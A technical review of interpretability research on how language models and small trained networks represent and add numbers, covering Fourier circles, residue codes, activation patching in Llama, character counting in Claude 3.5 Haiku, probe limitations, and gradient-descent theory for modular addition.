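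Patching between tasks showed that when the model answers a question about months, the result at layer 18 is the full sum, which the model has before it has the month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer 18 result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching, and for days and hours it worked at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made the model output 14. This succeeded in more than 60% of cases and never made the name of a month more likely. Prompts with the sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after patching.

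This also explains many of the errors. Llama gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, but patching can reveal the correct sum, 30. The patched sum was right for 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong, so in those cases the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

The evidence for days of the week is less consistent. After patching, sums involving weekdays came out 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they have no full explanation.

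Patching months into sums also had a side effect that they call an echo. The model often gave a high probability to 114 as well as 14, and sometimes it ranked 114 highest. The success rate of more than 60% includes these cases. They suggest that the copied state contains no information about hundreds because the calendar questions never involve sums above 100. A code with a range of 100 should also produce the echo, because 14 and 114 have the same phase on every circle whose period divides 100. Since Llama is about 95% accurate on sums up to 200, something else must distinguish the two in ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some of GPT-J's neurons affect its scores with a period of 200, which could separate 14 from 114.

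### The circles at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to recover the cosine and sine of a + b for every period up to 150. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, and the researchers singled out 50 and 100 partly because they fit base 10. The same probes found circles with these decimal periods on the questions about months, days and hours, even though those cycles have lengths 12, 7 and 24.

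They then used the probes to steer the model. In "four months after March", for example, they changed the phases from those of 7 to those of 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, this worked for all four tasks. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and results varied by prompt. Steering worked well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". Patching is better evidence than steering that the model adds in base 10, because it uses naturally occurring states. Steering shows that the circles can influence the answer, but not that they determine it at their normal size.

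The team also traced the sums to individual neurons. In the MLP of layer 18, they selected the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output overlaps most strongly with the directions that carry the result. The next table shows the model's accuracy when they silenced either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. The calendar questions in the table use steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons active in the MLP | The 28 neurons silenced | Guessing |
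|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Days | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks, but accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute. With only the 28 active, most of the new errors in addition occurred when both numbers were large. The selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

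Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron's output always lies along one fixed line on its circle, and its activity sets the output's size and sign. The six neurons with period 5, for instance, write in different directions, and their outputs add up to a vector that points roughly to the phase of the sum.

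These neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The rotation formulas need products of this kind. In one neuron, the first factor responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add has residue 1 modulo 5. In plain addition, the two inputs are less clearly separated, since both factors depend on both numbers.

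### Short circles add precision, not range

Goodfire calls the code a variant of a residue number system without coprime moduli. In its example, 17 has residue 1 modulo 2, residue 2 modulo 5, residue 7 modulo 10 and residue 17 modulo 100. The residue modulo 100 determines the other three, as well as the residues modulo 20 and 50, so the circles for these smaller moduli do not extend the range of numbers the code can represent.

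The code contains small pieces of a residue number system. The moduli 2 and 5 are coprime, and together they determine the units digit. The circles for 20 and 50 realign only after 100, so the code would cover the same range of numbers even without the longest circle. But while that circle is present, the others can only make its reading more precise.

Goodfire treats the purpose of the short circles as a somewhat open question and suggests that large circles are imprecise. A calculation supports this. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a phase error of more than 1.8° can produce a wrong answer. A decoder can start with the longest period and use each shorter one to refine the estimate, as in Mathis and colleagues' nested code for position. The table gives the phase error that this decoder can tolerate on every circle at once. It also gives the margin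 under the score formula from modular addition, with equal weights that sum to 1 and the numbers 0 to 99 as candidates.

| Periods | Tolerable phase error | Margin | Highest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.002 | off by 1 |
| 2, 5, 10, 100 | 16° | 0.05 | off by 10 |
| 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 36° | 0.19 | off by 1 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 51° | 0.42 | off by 20 or 40 |

Real models don't weight their circles equally, but two experiments fit the pattern. Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two neurons with period 2, one of which responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Probability then moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as the third row would suggest. The period-2 circle separates neighbouring numbers most, placing them exactly opposite each other, while on the other five circles they are at most 72° apart.

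The second row matches the mistakes of GPT-J, the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted those four periods. A number that is off by 10 agrees with the right answer on three of the circles and is only 36° away on the fourth. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. If the model were forgetting to carry, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they were not. Adding phases involves no carrying, so the likelier cause is an imprecise reading of the tens.

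Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could add using the line alone. They fitted a line to the model's representations of the numbers 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of their variance. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The line falls short because the remaining 0.3% corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large to identify a single whole number. They conjecture that the circles act as an error-correcting code. The circles carry redundant information, since the residues modulo 2 and 5 determine the residue modulo 10. Confirming the conjecture would require disturbing one circle and checking whether later layers bring it back into agreement with the others.

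The model needs the rough value as well as the short circles. For days of the week, the directions that carry the result overlap clearly only with the probes for periods of 10 or less, which cannot distinguish a sum of 2 from one of 12. Yet with Monday as 1, Llama correctly answered 20 of the 21 questions with sums up to 7 and 43 of the 49 with sums from 8 to 14. It could not have done so if it confused 2, 3 and 4 with 12, 13 and 14, so it must have some other information about size.

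The code is therefore nested, although its arithmetic resembles that of a residue number system because the model adds the phases on each circle separately. In Wei and colleagues' theory of nested grid codes, a module with a longer period needs more cells if its fields stay the same width, but a circle in activation space takes up two dimensions whatever its period, or one if the period is 2. All six circles and the line would fit into 12 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream. A circle with a period of 1,000 would take up no more dimensions than one with a period of 10, but neighbouring numbers on it would be only a third of a degree apart. The code is therefore limited by how precisely the network can set and read a phase, rather than by the number of neurons needed to cover a cycle. The periods increase by factors of 2 or 2.5, but this is not evidence that the network is saving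 neurons in the way Wei and colleagues propose for the brain. Many coin and banknote values increase by the same factors, probably also because of decimal notation.

### Counting characters on a rippled curve

Models also have to track quantities that never appear as digits in the text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters are already on the current line, although its tokens vary in length and the input does not include their lengths.

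Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Removing those dimensions in an early layer hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

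The same curve can also be described by ten features, each active over one stretch of the line, for example from 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65. The stretches overlap and become wider as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells on a track. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features in openly available models that also respond most strongly at a particular position in the line.

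The curve ripples because it has to fit into few dimensions. Ideally, each count would have a representation similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to all others, but that would take about as many dimensions as there are counts. For points arranged in a circle, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest Fourier components. As two counts get further apart, their similarity then falls, becomes negative and rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components capture nearly as much of the variance in Haiku's curve as the best possible directions, falling short by at most 10%.

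In this idealized version, the six dimensions form three circles whose periods are the full cycle, half of it and a third of it. The circles realign after one full cycle, so this is another nested code, but without decimal periods. Its periodic components can also produce features like place cells, because a sum of cosines peaks where their phases agree. The readout cells in Sreenivasan and Fiete's model of grid cells identify places in the same way.

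Haiku uses the curve's geometry to detect the end of a line. It represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and some attention heads apply a linear operation that aligns each count with a slightly larger width. The same operation works all along the curve, which is an approximate translation symmetry. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. A single head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined outputs differ between the two cases.

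## When a periodic signal carries a usable residue, and what produces it in language models

Researchers usually first notice the circles in a language model as peaks in a spectrum. They take the model's embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and use Fourier analysis to measure how strongly the embeddings vary at each period. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that are not transformers. Older word embeddings had the same peaks, and so did a list of how often each number occurs in text. The list doesn't come from a model, so the peaks alone can't show that a model has learned to represent residues.

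### What a Fourier spike measures

Suppose a model has embeddings e(0) to e(N − 1) for the numbers from 0 to N − 1. Their component with frequency ν, in cycles per step, is

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

where the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine. Apart from a constant, a pattern that repeats every T numbers contains only waves with the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in the spectrum at these frequencies. Fu and colleagues measure its strength by adding up the squared sizes of the components, and they call the total Φ_T.

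A residue class is the set of numbers that share a residue, such as 7, 17 and 27 for T = 10. The classes are linearly separable if a linear classifier can distinguish them. For each residue, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, then picks the residue with the highest result.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for linear separability. Their proof uses the fact that, if T divides N, Φ_T/N equals the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. A spike therefore shows that the average embedding differs between residues, but not how widely the members of each class scatter around their average.

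If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the representations of four even numbers lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line and those of four odd numbers all lie at 0, both class averages are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight numbers correctly.

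To show that a spike is not sufficient, they write each number as n = r + Tm, where r is the residue and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10, the number 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. They then place each number on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The term Bm has the same average in every residue class, so B changes neither Φ_T nor the distances between the class averages. It does change the scatter within each class. The table shows this for the numbers 0 to 999 with A = 5.

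| | B = 0.03 | B = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 7 | 35 | 35 |
| Position of 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Position of 17 | 35.03 | 95 |
| Position of 997 | 37.97 | 5,975 |
| Distance between neighbouring class averages | 5 | 5 |
| Best possible accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 10.9% |

When B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, well apart from the others. When B is 60, the numbers lie in their normal order, so the residues repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each residue, and only about one in ten of the numbers in a stretch has the residue assigned to that stretch.

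The construction works only because both terms lie along the same line. If they lay on independent axes, as Fu and colleagues describe them in their summary, a probe could ignore the block axis and read the residue perfectly. In an embedding with a thousand dimensions, the residue can be unreadable despite a strong spike only if the members of each class scatter widely in the directions that separate the classes.

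### A strong spike with no readable residue

This happens in real networks, including the LSTM mentioned earlier, which had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer but no readable residues. Fu and colleagues trained these and other networks, most with about 300 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Their tokenizer has one token for each number from 0 to 999. They score a probe by rescaling its accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%:

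κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The transformer scored 96 at modulus 2 and 85 at modulus 10. The LSTM scored near 0 at every modulus. In the direction that best separated the LSTM's residue classes, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies. Writers favour round numbers, so 30 and 40 are more common than 31 and 41, and the frequencies rise and fall with a period of 10. But a number's frequency does not identify its last digit, because small numbers such as 7 are also common. Zhou, Fu and colleagues likewise report in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect how often the numbers occur in text.

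Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, raised its score to 85 at modulus 2 and 39 at modulus 10. The failure therefore came from how the layers were connected, not from their number.

The transformer scores only 64 at modulus 5, which is odd because its probe for modulus 10 is right about 87% of the time. The last digit determines the residue modulo 5, so that probe's answers would also give the residue modulo 5 at least 87% of the time, yet the direct probe for modulus 5 is right only 71% of the time. A likely reason is that 2 and 7 have the same residue modulo 5 but lie opposite each other on a circle with period 10, where a linear classifier can't group them without including the digits between them. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is there in a form that a linear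 probe can't use.

### Which features of text make residues readable

To find out where the readable residues come from, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and changed its training data or how much of the data it could process at once. All the runs produced nearly the same spikes, but the probe scores differed widely.

| Training condition | Score at modulus 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
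| At most 8 numbers in view at once | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens in view | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53 |
| Only 8 tokens in view | 52 |
| Only 1 number in view | 45 |
| Only 2 tokens in view | 41 |
| Numbers from other documents in place of the originals | 29 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | about 0 |

Replacing the numbers with random ones that keep the original frequencies removes their connection with the surrounding words and with each other. The spikes remained after this change, so the frequencies alone are enough to produce spikes, but not readable residues.

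Numbers swapped in from other documents still form realistic sequences but no longer fit the words around them. The swap lowered the score by 57 points, so much of the information about a number's last digit comes from the surrounding words. The experiment does not show which words matter.

Other numbers matter too, since limiting the model to one number at a time lowered the score by 40 points. Part of that loss may come from the shorter text available to the model around each number. The transformer still scored 45, compared with 29 for word2vec, an older method of learning embeddings from neighbouring words, on the full text.

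The model trained on the original text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the model trained on random numbers. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that readable residues help with arithmetic. But training on random numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, including their size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residues.

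Different architectures did better with different optimizers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. The transformer scored 85 with Muon, a recent optimizer, and 72 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, also did better with Muon (78 to 70). Mamba-2, another recurrent network, did slightly better with AdamW (80 to 77).

In all these runs, the scores for moduli such as 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, probably because of decimal notation. The last digit of a number determines its residue modulo 2, 5 and 10, and the last two digits determine its residue modulo 4, where the transformer scored 35. The residue modulo 3 or 7 depends on every digit, so the words and numbers that tend to appear with particular final digits provide little information about that residue.

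This limit does not hold for all models. Fu and colleagues probed models that others had trained and found that GPT-2 was at chance for modulus 3, but Llama 3 8B scored almost 100. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 99 at modulus 3, 84 at modulus 7 and 92 at modulus 9. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters also scored 99 at modulus 3, so size is not the only factor. It is unclear whether any of these models use such residues.

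### How tokens and number bases impose a modulus

Training on sums alone can also produce readable residues, but this depends on how the tokenizer divides the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition with up to nine digits, using a tokenizer that splits long numbers into groups of three. For 123,456 + 700,800, the last groups add up to 1,256, so the model has to write 256 and carry 1. The first groups and the carry then give 824. In general, each group of the answer is

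cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

so ordinary addition becomes a series of additions modulo 1,000. The models used the same table of embeddings to read numbers and to score possible answers, which put direct pressure on the embeddings to represent residues. With either optimizer, the probes for moduli 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfect.

Addition with numbers up to 999 had no such effect. Each number was a single token and no sum exceeded 999, so no sum wrapped round. The examples would be identical in arithmetic modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111, so the task favours no particular period. With Muon, spikes appeared at periods unrelated to 10, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new sums after about 1.5 billion tokens, and another never did. The lack of a favoured period may also explain why GPT-2-XL developed no circles when Zhou and colleagues trained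 it from random weights on small sums.

Another test kept six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens again led to readable residues, but six-digit tokens did not. This fits the explanation, although a vocabulary with up to a million number tokens also gives the model far fewer examples of each token.

Which residues can be read from a model also depends on the number base. A model that learned addition in base 10 had readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10, and one that used base 15 had them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and no probe beat chance. The decimal periods in language models therefore come from how people write numbers.

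Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the Chinese remainder theorem, but this can't be the whole explanation. The theorem lets the bases 10 and 15 be split into coprime factors, 2 × 5 and 3 × 5, but not 16, which is a power of 2. It also lets 91 be split into 7 × 13, yet McCracken and colleagues' networks did not favour those factors when they learned addition modulo 91. Nor does the theorem explain why the model in base 16 failed to represent whether a number is odd or even, since in every base a sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd.

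The model in base 16 could still be adding by rotation on circles with arbitrary frequencies, like those in the networks trained modulo 113. Odd and even numbers can alternate around such a circle, in which case no straight line would separate them. So failed probes at small moduli don't rule out a residue code with a large modulus.

### Circles that come from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle of months without referring to arithmetic. Their theory starts from how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability of finding them together and P(i)P(j) the probability expected by chance. The normalized excess is

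M(i, j) = 2 × (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings whose dot products approximate M. (The dot product of two embeddings is high when they are long and point in similar directions.)

For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. January and February, for example, occur together about as often as November and December. Replacing every month with the next one therefore preserves all the dot products, and so all the lengths and angles. This replacement must be a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement, and repeating it twelve times must return every month to its starting point. The embeddings must therefore consist of circles on which each month advances by a twelfth of a turn, or by two twelfths, three twelfths and so on.

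The size of each circle depends on how M changes with distance. Months occur together less often the further apart they are in the year, and the frequency falls smoothly. A smooth change consists mostly of slow waves, so the largest circle is the one that takes a whole year to complete. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so by the same reasoning they form an open curve with ripples.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the theory on 17 million words of Wikipedia. For pairs of months, distance in the year explained 87% of the variance in M, and the predicted positions on the two largest circles closely matched the learned embeddings. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar circle in a small transformer trained only to recall which words had already appeared in a passage. Training did not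 require adding months in either case.

The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics for all pairs of months, the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", vary with the season, and each month's connections with them are enough to place it on the circle. Ten strongly seasonal words were sufficient, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

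This theory fits Fu and colleagues' experiments well. M corrects for how common each word is, so the theory leaves out the word frequencies that are enough to produce spikes. Replacing every number in a text with a random draw gives all numbers the same connections with other words. The theory then gives them all the same embedding, which agrees with the probe's failure on such text. The spikes that remain must come from effects of word frequency that the theory omits.

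However, the theory does not yet explain the decimal periods. If numbers simply occurred together less often the further apart they were, the slow waves would dominate, without separate peaks at 2, 5 and 10. For those peaks to appear, how often numbers occur together would also have to depend on their last digits, for example because writers often list 10, 20 and 30 together. The theory also strictly covers only simple word embeddings. A transformer can extract more from the same text, as its higher probe scores show.

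Tokenizers can also introduce periodicity directly through the input. Gemma 2 2B reads numbers one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because they end in the same digits.

Karkada and colleagues suggest that similar statistics might explain grid cells, because an animal that predicts its next position also learns from places that tend to occur close together. They did not test this on neural recordings.

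### From a spectrum to a mechanism

A peak in a spectrum is therefore only a reason to look for a residue code. Finding the same peak in several models does not strengthen the evidence if they all learned from similar text. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models from three families share the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Random word pieces showed no such agreement. But this control does not rule out the influence of how often each number appears in text, which would be similar in all the models' training data.

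The absence of a clear periodic pattern is not conclusive either. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sine waves that recovers the exact value of a number from most models' embeddings. The probe worked poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, a lower error rate than six of the other seven models they tested.

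Even when the residues of both inputs are readable, the model may not have computed the residue of their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Linear probes recovered the last digits of the two inputs with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with 13%, compared with 10% for guessing. A linear probe can't calculate the sum's last digit from the inputs' residues, because adding phases requires multiplying coordinates.

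A model may also use only part of the geometry that researchers can see. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B represents numbers on a curve but largely relies on straight directions to decide which of two numbers is larger. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies a much smaller network trained to track the largest number in a sequence. A probe read the numbers' values almost perfectly, but along a direction only weakly aligned with the one that controlled the comparison.

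Stronger evidence comes from changing the representation and observing the effect on the answers, as Feucht and colleagues did when they patched sums between tasks in Llama. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its circles more regular. The training used questions about months and rewarded only the shape of the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The model received no feedback on its answers, but its accuracy on a test with steps of up to 95 months rose from 36% to 73%, compared with 72% after ordinary training on the correct answers.

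This result links the circles to the model's arithmetic, but more regular circles did not produce the improvement on their own. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 37%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so the training must also have changed something outside the circles it targeted.

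## Why gradient descent picks Fourier features for modular addition

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error. A network trained this way on addition modulo 113 usually learns to represent the numbers as points on circles, although the training data contain no angles. It could instead learn the sums as a table of 12,769 unrelated facts. It learns circles partly because modular addition is simplest when written in terms of waves. The rest of the explanation depends on how training works, and the theorems about that cover only simplified networks.

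### Waves and shifts

Adding 1 modulo p moves every number one place around a cycle. The wave with frequency k is especially simple to shift. Written with complex numbers, its value at n is

f(n) = exp(2πikn/p)

and moving one place along multiplies every value by the same constant, exp(2πik/p). Only these waves have that property. If one step multiplies a pattern by a constant ω, then p steps multiply it by ω^p. But p steps lead back to the start, so ω^p must be 1, and the only such constants are the p values above, one for each frequency.

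When a pattern is written as a sum of waves, a shift multiplies each wave by its own constant and never mixes frequencies. Mathematicians therefore call shifts diagonal in the Fourier basis. The same waves work for shifts of any size, because every shift is the shift by 1 repeated.

The addition table splits up in the same way. Let the target be 1 if c is the right answer to a + b, and 0 if it is not. For an odd modulus,

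target(a, b, c) = 1/p + (2/p) × Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Apart from the constant, this is the score formula of Nanda and colleagues' network with every frequency included at equal weight. Each term combines waves in a, b and c that share one frequency, so the problem separates into one independent problem per frequency. All of them are worth the same. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyses a simplified network that multiplies its inputs directly and starts from extremely small weights. It learns one frequency at a time, and each lowers the squared error by the same fraction, 1/p.

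These facts about the task don't determine what a network learns, because very different networks can solve it. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two neurons are enough if each computes a sine. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that gets every sum right although its weights are not concentrated on particular frequencies.

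*Probability-Signature Dynamics* explains how the task affects training. If the training data include every pair, then for any fixed a, the answer b + a is a shift of b. While the weights are small, these shifts determine the main terms of the gradient, so each frequency grows or shrinks independently of the others. Missing pairs and wrong labels disturb this separation, but the disturbance averages to zero over random choices of training data.

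### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues asked which network has the largest margin for a given total size of its weights. Their network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds

(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. Squaring produces the term u(a) × v(b), which supplies the multiplication that the rotation formulas need.

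The theorem requires an odd prime modulus, training on all p² pairs and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. Under these assumptions, in every network with the largest possible margin, each active neuron's u, v and w are waves that share a single frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Every such network also has at least one neuron for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

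A neuron should use a single frequency because that maximizes its contribution to the average gap between right and wrong answers. The contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three magnitudes, one each from u, v and w. The sum of the squared magnitudes is limited. Splitting that sum evenly between two frequencies divides each magnitude by √2 and each product by 2.83, so the two products add up to only 71% of the original one.

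The margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, so it is largest when all the wrong answers tie, as in the example with modulus 13. A tie requires the network as a whole to use every frequency at equal weight.

In experiments, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero, and an ordinary penalty on large weights, about 90% of the power was at one frequency.

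The connection to training comes from an earlier theorem, which shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the weights with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest margin. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds those weights. And since the network trains on every pair, the result can't explain why networks answer correctly on pairs they haven't seen.

### Competition within each neuron

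In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, published in February 2026, He, Wang, Chen and Yang follow the weights during training. Their theory also assumes squaring neurons and a complete table, and it starts from small random weights. Every neuron then begins with a little of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. The neuron uses the same input weights for a and b, so the output phase should be twice the input phase, and D is the angle by which it misses. Early in training, these quantities change at the rates

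dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency grows faster if it is already large and well aligned. If D is more than 90°, the frequency shrinks at first. When α and β start out equal, D moves towards zero, by the third equation, and growth then speeds up.

Small differences at the start therefore become large. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, with α equal to √2 × β, the ratio that α and β approach as they grow, and one frequency starts 10% larger. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold, so the larger is now 11 times the size of the other. Better initial alignment has a similar effect. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment is very likely to dominate the neuron.

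Neurons barely affect one another at this stage, and each starts from its own random weights, so they settle on different frequencies. In an experiment with modulus 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases of the neurons at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

Squaring also produces unwanted terms, but the even spread of phases makes most of them cancel across neurons. Two remain, and they raise the scores of 2a and 2b by half as much as the right answer's score is raised. For 3 + 8, 6 and 16 therefore score higher than other wrong answers but lower than 11. In Morwani and colleagues' best network, by contrast, all wrong answers tie.

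The two theories are related because, while the weights are small, reducing the usual training loss is nearly the same as increasing the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. But that average doesn't depend on which frequencies the network combines, so early training doesn't favor frequencies that work well together. The variety of frequencies comes from the random starting weights.

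Squaring neurons simplify the theory but train badly because a few of them outgrow the rest. ReLU neurons train well and behave similarly, though they also contain small amounts of other frequencies, mostly low multiples of the main one. When He, Wang, Chen and Yang replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. With cubing, it fell to 3.6%, slightly below guessing. The trained network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that, like squaring, gives the same output for an input and its negative.

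### Other groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the theory from modular addition to all finite groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 ways of rearranging four cards. Their order may matter, unlike in addition. The counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. It assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices, and it can't be split into smaller representations. For modular addition, each matrix is a single complex number, and the representations are the Fourier waves.

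He and colleagues proved that, from random initial weights, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation and its mirror image, the counterpart of a wave running backwards. If the representation's matrices are larger than 1×1, the neuron's weights use only a rank-one part. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, data covering the complete table, and an idealized training procedure that fixes the overall scale of the output while the features form. The proof that the trained network answers every question correctly covers only groups in which the order of the elements doesn't matter, and for other groups the evidence is experimental.

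In the experiment with the 24 rearrangements, neurons more often learned representations with large matrices, even though those with small matrices could have raised the training objective further. Random initial weights give the larger representations a bigger share, so the starting point mattered more than the quality of the final solution.

He and colleagues also trained a network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, which a residue number system would split into the moduli 3 and 5. Of the seven available circles, one gives the residue modulo 3, two give the residue modulo 5, and four place all 15 numbers at different points. The neurons were spread almost evenly over all seven circles, so most did not represent the residue modulo 3 or modulo 5. This agrees with McCracken and colleagues' result for modulus 91.

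### A neuron that never becomes periodic

Memana (2026) showed in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron doesn't have to settle on one frequency. The example is a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay on the complete addition table, for any prime modulus of at least 5. At the start, only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, and the neuron's output lowers the score of the right answer. Training reduces the neuron's activity until no pair activates it. The gradient is then zero, so the weights stop changing.

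Each list of weights now has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Such a spike contains every frequency equally, so with p = 113 each of the 56 frequencies has 1/56 of the total energy. In a second example, from an appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted, the neuron stays active but memorizes only one entry of the table.

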